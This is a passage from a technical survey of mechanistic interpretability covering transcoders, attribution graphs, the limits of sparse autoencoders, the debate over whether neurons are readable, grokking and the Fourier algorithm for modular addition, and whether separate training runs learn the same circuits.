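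f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

Researchers can then remove the MLP and run the transcoder in its place. Each feature i now has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same position is

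fᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ)

Only the activation fᵢ depends on the input. If eⱼ · dᵢ is 0.3 and fᵢ is 2, the earlier feature contributes 0.6 to the later one.

In 2025 Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones, to build what it called attribution graphs. The procedure for one prompt is roughly this:

1. Run the model and record where every attention head looks and how layer normalisation rescales each vector. Hold all of these fixed.
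2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Add back whatever the transcoders got wrong as separate "error nodes", so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
3. Compute the direct contributions between tokens, features, error nodes and logits. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions are linear and simply add up.
4. Remove nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, and group the remaining features by meaning.

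The researchers applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, using a dictionary of 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital city. Both groups fed features that promote "Austin". A weaker path ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. To check the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted the activations of California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Like patching results for whole heads, this is good evidence of the path, in which the model looks up the state first and then its capital.

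The Dallas graph is one of the successes. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they saw only a fraction of the computation. Reading a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with transcoders and leaving out the error nodes preserved the most likely next token about half the time. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so finding a general algorithm requires comparing many graphs.

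Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the output by changing which tokens the name mover heads attend to. A graph that takes each head's attention pattern as given would show "Mary" moving to the output, but not why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John".

### Where the dictionaries fail

Transcoders and SAEs both assume that a network has a definite set of features for training to find. Several results make this doubtful.

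A larger dictionary tends to split features into narrower ones. In the one-layer transformer, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one mostly for digits, one mostly for letters and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. None of these features is wrong, but their number depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

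Absorption is more harmful because a feature that seems to detect a property can miss some cases of it. Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on particular words that start with S. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the word "short" activates one feature for its first letter and another for the word itself, each with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. The penalty is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can represent the same vector with strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower the penalty if the feature for "short" absorbs the information about the first letter, and the first-letter feature then does not activate on "short". A researcher who used that feature as a detector would have no warning of which words it misses.

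The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs, and since the model and data were fixed, the differences come from the SAE.

As another check, researchers trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers, and automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Some features of the trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but the usual average scores could not show this. The scores may be similar because text already consists of sparse, recognisable parts, which random layers largely preserve. In that case, a feature can be readable and still reflect the text more than the network, which is another instance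 of the dead salmon problem.

SAEs have also disappointed in practical tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on unfamiliar data, while probes built on SAE features did worse. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. SAEs may still be useful for exploration, when nobody yet knows what to probe for. But the result weakens the hope that they had recovered the model's own variables, because a detector built from the right variables should work well on new data.

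### Splitting the weights, or training a simpler network

One response is to split the parameters instead of the activations. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple pieces, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, each of which reads the input along one direction v and writes along one direction u. There are infinitely many such sums, so the method must include a criterion for choosing one. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) looks for a set of pieces most of which can be removed on any given input with little effect on the output. An auxiliary network predicts the importance g of each piece for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay nearly the same, while a penalty pushes the importances down. A piece can therefore have a low g only if the network's output is nearly the same with or without it.

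This method has an advantage over SAEs because its pieces have to add up to the weights the network really uses, so structure that exists only in the data should be less of a problem. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. In newer evidence from language models, Linsefors (2026) points out in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a successor called VPD found fewer active pieces in a language model's MLPs than there were neurons. One would expect more active pieces than neurons if MLPs packed many more mechanisms than neurons into the same space.

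In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which limits how tangled the circuits can become. One model learned to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It used two neurons in the first MLP, one that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers with the same pretraining loss.

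The result is probably the clearest account of an algorithm in any trained language model, but nobody would deploy the model it describes. The researchers estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of the same ability. An ordinary transformer may also solve the task differently.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, divides nothing. It translates an intermediate vector into words. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at some layer by the model's final matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The Jacobian lens first corrects for those layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here recording how much each entry of a later vector changes when an entry of the intermediate vector changes. Averaging Jacobians over a large number of token positions gives one matrix J for each layer, and the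 readout for an intermediate vector h is roughly

scores over the vocabulary = W_out J h

where W_out is the final matrix. In the Dallas example, a successful readout from the middle layers would put "Texas" near the top, although the model never writes that word.

Some token positions produce very noisy derivatives, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activations into clusters, computing a Jacobian for each cluster and combining them with learned weights. The weights mostly discarded the bad clusters. The resulting J++ lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though this was an early result. Both versions are linear approximations, like attribution patching, and a readout in vocabulary tokens will poorly represent any concept that has no word of its own.

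### Were the neurons readable all along?

In his October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that most of this machinery is unnecessary. He helped write *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay makes separate arguments about InceptionV1 and language models, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

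Nick Cammarata holds that the early tools for studying InceptionV1 misled everyone, himself included. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the images researchers optimised to excite a neuron picked up whiskers and fur because the training set contains so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the optimisation close to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it. They found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including fox faces, flames and jets of water from fireboats, and that round objects suppress it.

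*Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, the original example of superposition. According to 高, the team now finds that these neurons respond to anything that faces the camera symmetrically. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the supposed car signal from the combination. This is a serious objection, because superposition is only useful to a network if something downstream can recover the feature.

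Cammarata then retrained the network with architectural improvements that are now common, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were now easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible, though small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. These results show that a network of the original's size can do the job with readable neurons. They are weaker evidence about the original network itself, because its architecture was different and Cammarata still calls its deep layers messy when he retrains it.

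高's most direct test of superposition was to cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and train from scratch. The layer had no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass the bottleneck. He reports that all ten neurons were readable and had become broader. For example, a single neuron for curves and loops took the place of ten detectors for curves at different angles. The superposition account seems to predict that each neuron would respond to a jumble of features. But curves appear in almost every photograph, and the three-feature example shows that overlap helps only when features are rare, so a layer full of common features may be one of the least likely places to find superposition.

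Some older evidence favors sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that did not show up in single neurons and that filled gaps in the known family. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with fewer meanings. However, Cammarata finds that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the neurons they come from.

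The argument about language models relies on new measurements. In recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, would count as two poles with one job each. He concedes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and on whether weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

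Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the claim more precise in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. The researchers still found some polysemantic neurons.

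*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that soon followed, tested how far the sparsity result extends. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure had also left out an MLP that processes every token. With that MLP included, the model needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the limit. The reply did not test whether each neuron is readable, but it shows that an explanation built from readable neurons might still have hundreds of thousands of parts per token, and that the number grows with the model.

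The most helpful contribution to this dispute may be to ask what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the Jacobian lens to read the vector that each neuron writes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look polysemantic. Among the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

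*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The need for compression is certainly greater in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, all writing into a stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be perpendicular. She also argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference for the network to compute reliably. If she is right, the neurons could be readable even though the vectors that pass between layers are not, and SAEs on the residual stream would still be useful.

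Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not significantly change his views. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% figure, because even with a label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out nearly all of the circuits.

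Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and develops related uses during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the finished network, such a neuron looks the same whether the later use grew out of the first or ended up there by chance. Cammarata says he has seen this growth everywhere he has looked. To check this, others would have to follow the same neurons from checkpoint to checkpoint and see whether the intermediate use appears before the final one.

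## A complete case: modular addition and delayed generalisation

Researchers have followed one algorithm through training, from random parameters to a finished computation that they understand almost completely. The task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12. There are only p² pairs of numbers, so researchers can test a network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

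### Generalisation long after memorisation

Interest in such tasks began with a result from OpenAI. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The researchers called this grokking, meaning generalisation long after the network has fitted the training examples.

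The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. With larger training sets, the two accuracies tended to rise together. On a task of rearranging five objects, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the training set was around 25–30% of the table. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised within the allotted training time, even with 95% of the table.

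Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes the researchers tried. But the famous million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with several later explanations.

### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113. The input was a, b and an equals sign, and the network gave its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass over the data). Training lasted 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay. The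 network fitted the training pairs early, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The algorithm is:

1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.

2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

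   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the results for a few frequencies, each with its own weight α:

   logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

The second step is the hard one because it multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which no linear layer can do. Two of the attention heads do part of this multiplication, since a head multiplies its values by attention weights that also depend on the input. The third step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer c, so the weights can store them. The network never has to subtract p, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same angle.

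Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. Each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7. They sum to 462.9, which is the same direction as 102.9, the angle for 2. The logits, with every α set to 1, are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
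| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 above the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 3. Adding k = 3 lowers the scores of those two and raises the margin over the best wrong answer to 1.60, whereas doubling the first column would have raised it only to 0.75. Adding k = 3 helps more because the waves all peak at the right answer but differ at the wrong ones.

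This matters far more when p is 113. A single frequency would give a margin of about 0.0015, and the network would have to multiply its logits by about 6,500 to get a lead of 10. The main network in the study used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one, but with frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

### Evidence for the algorithm

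Nanda and colleagues first found the waves in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and there are 56 possible frequencies when p is 113. The embedding matrix had substantial components at only six of them, and later parts of the network used five. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, but alone it shows only that the weights are periodic.

Next they checked the trigonometry. If the network uses this algorithm, its output weights should read only ten directions from the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Those ten directions reproduced the matrix from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency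 explained over 85% of the variance.

The interventions gave the strongest evidence. When the researchers kept only those ten directions in the MLP's output, the test loss halved, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed only those ten, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. The network did slightly better with only the ten directions because the rest of the MLP's output was noise, whereas the indirect object circuit had performed worse than its full model.

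The same algorithm appeared in networks trained from four other seeds, each using a different set of three or four frequencies. It also appeared with other moduli and in networks with two layers. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay fit it less cleanly. At the lowest dropout rate, the formula explained only 71–74% of the variance in the logits. Later researchers have described rival algorithms for the same task, so the evidence supports this account of these networks but doesn't show that every network must add this way.

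### Three phases behind one jump

Once Nanda's team knew the algorithm, they could measure its development at earlier checkpoints. They wanted progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that track how far a structure has formed before it shows in the network's behaviour. Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2022 for a different task. Nanda's team derived their measures from the circuit they had already reverse-engineered.

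Both of their measures start with a Fourier transform of the logits. For restricted loss, they keep only a constant and the waves in a+b at the finished network's five frequencies, then compute the loss. A low restricted loss means the circuit can do the task on its own. For excluded loss, they remove only those five frequencies and compute the loss on the training data. A low excluded loss means the network can still answer the training questions without the circuit, so it must have memorised them.

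| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually came to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers for the training questions, though the training and test losses showed little sign of this change. Test loss stayed high because the memorised part still added large, wrong logits on unseen pairs. Test performance improved suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removed that part. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup, which fits this account. Saphra's warning about studying only the final checkpoint applies here,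 since the finished network contains hardly any trace of the earlier memorised solution.

A weakness of both measures is that the researchers needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to look for. They could avoid this by computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, but they would still have to know that the circuit consists of waves. They also could not use either measure to predict when the jump would come. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five seeds, but the later phases came at different times.

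Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that such measures track grokking without explaining it. They propose a simpler one, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σᵢ ‖embedding(i+1) − embedding(i)‖

They report that the measure follows the test loss closely, and they argue that weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform. The measure is easier to compute, but it would also fall if weight decay shrank every embedding by the same factor, so it gives much less information about which algorithm is forming. More usefully, they also argue that the way the training examples are spread over the table limits the test accuracy that grokking can reach, and that random splits had hidden this because they usually cover the table well.

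### Why the circuit displaces the memorised answers

The three phases do not explain why a network keeps changing after it answers every training question correctly. One reason is that its loss is still above zero. The loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit rises further above the others, so reducing it always favours larger logits, which usually require larger weights. Weight decay counteracts this growth by pulling the weights towards zero.

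Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a theory on this tension. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

where α now sets the strength of weight decay. Suppose the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 200 to produce a certain logit and the generalising circuit needs 100. Replacing the first with the second leaves the predictions on the training set unchanged and halves the penalty. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening one and weakening the other, even at 100% training accuracy.

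According to the theory, grokking needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The researchers tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where only the strength of each table could change. When the generalising table was made less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately.

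The theory also covers the effect of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a circuit that really adds needs no change. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues made four predictions from this and confirmed them on modular addition:

- *Efficiency.* They obtained purely memorising networks by training on random labels. These needed larger weights for the same logits as the dataset grew, and generalising networks did not.
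- *Ungrokking.* They took a network that had generalised perfectly and continued training it on a small part of the same data. Below a certain size, its test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.
- *No effect of weight decay on the threshold.* The collapse came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, since the strength cancels out when one compares the two circuits.
- *Semi-grokking.* Near the critical size, some networks should settle on a mixture. Of 200 runs, at least six clearly did, and one ended with a test accuracy of 83%.

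Ungrokking is the most impressive of these. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed training examples. The theory predicted roughly where the collapse would occur, and few explanations of grokking have made such a risky prediction. Semi-grokking is weaker support because the theory allowed it but did not require it.

Weight decay is also the theory's main problem. Nanda and colleagues never saw their networks grok without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), and excluded loss did not rise in the unregularised run they examined, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Yet the million-step network did grok without regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking takes longer when weight decay is low. This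 is plausible, but they did not test it. They also do not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

### Why training finds waves

Efficiency explains why training should favour a good circuit, but not why the circuit consists of waves, or why one network uses frequency 14 and another 40. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answered much of this for a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. The main experiments used p = 23 and 512 neurons.

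After training, each neuron's weights formed a single wave on the input side and another of the same frequency on the output side:

input weight for number j = α cos(wj + φ)

output weight for answer j = β cos(wj + ψ)

Here α and β are the sizes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, which say how far each wave is shifted. In the trained network, ψ was always twice φ. To see why this helps, suppose that the neuron squares its input. With α and β set to 1, its contribution to the logit for c is

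[cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ)]² cos(wc+2φ)

= cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The first term in the last bracket peaks at the right answer, and doubling the phase removes φ from it. The other two terms are noise and still contain φ. The phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so when the network adds their outputs, the noise terms cancel and the first term remains.

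The factor in front does not cancel, so it can raise the logits of wrong answers. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, a network of this kind that uses all three frequencies has logits proportional to 2.5 for the right answer (2), 0.75 for 1 and 3, and −1 for the rest. The false peaks at 1 and 3 correspond to 4 + 4 and 5 + 5. They are harmless as long as the right answer's logit stays well above theirs.

The researchers trained with ReLU instead of squaring. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value after training, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, when they replaced it with the cube. This supports the analysis, which relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring and the absolute value do.

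At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency at once. He and colleagues showed that while the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently of the others. Writing D for the misalignment 2φ − ψ, the growth is approximately

dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D

A frequency grows fastest when D is near zero, and D moves towards zero over time. Large waves also grow disproportionately fast, because the right-hand sides of the equations contain products of sizes. If the phases are aligned and α has reached its usual ratio to β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one frequency then starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second grows only about ninefold in the time the first grows a hundredfold. A small head start in size or alignment at random initialisation is therefore enough to decide which frequency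 takes over the neuron. The researchers proved that when all frequencies start at the same size, the best-aligned one dominates with high probability.

They then trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay and described grokking in three stages:

1. The network memorises the training pairs. Rough waves are already forming, mixed with many unwanted frequencies. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because this network treats a + b and b + a identically. On pairs it has seen in neither order, it fails completely.
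2. The prediction loss keeps enlarging the dominant waves while weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply.
3. The prediction loss is almost zero, so weight decay does nearly all the work. It removes the last noise, and test accuracy creeps up to 100%.

These stages do not match Nanda's phases one to one. In the transformer, the weights shrank while the circuit formed, and the final frequencies played no part in memorisation. In the simpler network, the weights were still growing in the second stage, and memorisation already produced a rough version of the final solution. The two studies used different architectures, moduli and shares of the data, so it is hard to say which of these explains the mismatch. In both, weight decay removes what the general solution doesn't need. The proofs by He cover an easier case than the grokking experiment, with squared activations, tiny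 starting weights and the complete table as training data.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, started from the training data and did not have to assume waves in advance. Their approach therefore avoids another objection one might raise against He's team, that they looked for waves because earlier researchers had found them. When a = 1, the answers are the values of b shifted by one place around the circle. When a = 2, they are shifted by two, and so on. These shifts control the largest terms of the gradient early in training. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves are the natural units in which the weights can grow independently.

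In this account, weight decay also eliminates some neurons. If no frequency in a neuron grows fast enough to outpace the decay, the whole neuron shrinks towards zero. The researchers also tested different strengths of decay after giving a tenth of the training pairs random labels. Without decay, the network memorised all the training data and got none of the test pairs right. With a little decay, it generalised but still reproduced the false labels. With five times as much, it generalised and stopped reproducing them. When the researchers doubled that amount, the network failed to learn.

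The method can make predictions before training. For bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, it predicts that the weights will develop patterns of plus and minus ones called the Hadamard basis, and the trained weights did. In a very small test, with p = 7 and 50 neurons, about half the neurons settled on a dominant frequency. A simplified model based on the theory correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. This is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence, because there were only three frequencies to choose from. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

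### How much applies to language models

These experiments used a tiny, closed table of examples, thousands of passes over it and strong weight decay. A language model is trained on most of its text about once, so it has far less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. Even in the toy setting, the delay appeared only under some conditions. When Nanda's team trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once. With a modulus of 401 and 30% of the pairs, they could not produce grokking at any weight decay they tried. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a non-standard setup.

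Varma and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a large model would show one dramatic jump. Their explanation requires an inefficient circuit that forms quickly and an efficient one that forms slowly, with nothing in between. Language modelling draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably have a range of speeds and efficiencies.

Studies of actual pretraining partly agree. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled, and paired each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose later, a pattern they call local grokking, but they found no single delayed jump. The comparison is loose, because they count a text as memorised once its loss is low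 and stable, which can happen before the model has trained on that text. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar lag for five grammatical phenomena in models of 35 to 130 million parameters, using exposure to examples in the training text in place of the usual split between training and test data.

Delayed generalisation is also poor evidence that a general circuit has formed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes transformers that generalised late without forming the expected circuit, and reports that the circuits that formed transferred poorly to new facts. With enough examples of how to combine facts, models could be trained for much less time and do equally well.

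Sudden learning can also happen without delayed generalisation. Nanda's team trained a transformer on five-digit addition with fresh random numbers at every step, so that it almost never saw the same sum twice. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking, but they fell in abrupt steps as the network learned each digit of the answer. When the team restricted the training set to 700 sums, test loss again fell long after training loss.

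## Whether separate training runs find the same algorithm

The networks that Nanda's team trained from five seeds all used waves to add, but with different sets of frequencies. The theory of He and colleagues explains the difference, because random starting values determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. Whether the five networks learned the same algorithm depends on how much two networks must have in common for their algorithms to count as the same. Olah's third claim from 2020, that analogous features and circuits form across models, became known as the universality hypothesis. The evidence for it at the time was anecdotal and came from curve detectors.

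The hypothesis matters to people who analyze trained networks, because a circuit in GPT-2 small is of limited interest if the next training run would produce a different one. It matters as much to people who study training, because it is hard to explain why gradient descent produces an algorithm that appears in only one run. Sawant and Krejčí consider the effort to understand language models practically doomed if the hypothesis is false.

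The universality hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, networks follow the same principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary components. If only the weak form holds, researchers can still learn a family of algorithms from small networks and then work out which one a new network uses.

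### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested this on modular addition. They call the algorithm that Nanda's team found the Clock, because it adds two angles. They also found a second algorithm, the Pizza, which does not need the multiplication that attention helps with in the Clock. It starts with the same circle of numbers but takes the midpoint between a and b:

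midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The two algorithms give these logits:

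Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Modulo 7 with k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for every pair. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 5 + 1, because 5 and 1 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers far apart on one are closer on another. With k = 3, the logit for 5 + 1 rises to 0.62. The networks in He's study have a similar factor, cos²(w(a−b)/2), because they also add the inputs before applying a nonlinearity.

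Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the possible input pairs. A network with ordinary attention learned the Clock, and one whose attention weights were fixed and equal learned the Pizza. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

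They then blended the two designs using an "attention rate", where 0 meant fixed attention, 1 meant ordinary attention, and values in between gave a weighted mixture. Among networks with circular embeddings, low rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary. The boundary moved to higher rates in wider networks, perhaps because width adds more to the linear layers than to attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Ordinary attention did not always produce a Clock. At a width of 1,024, the researchers obtained a Pizza after several tries. In one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then disappeared.

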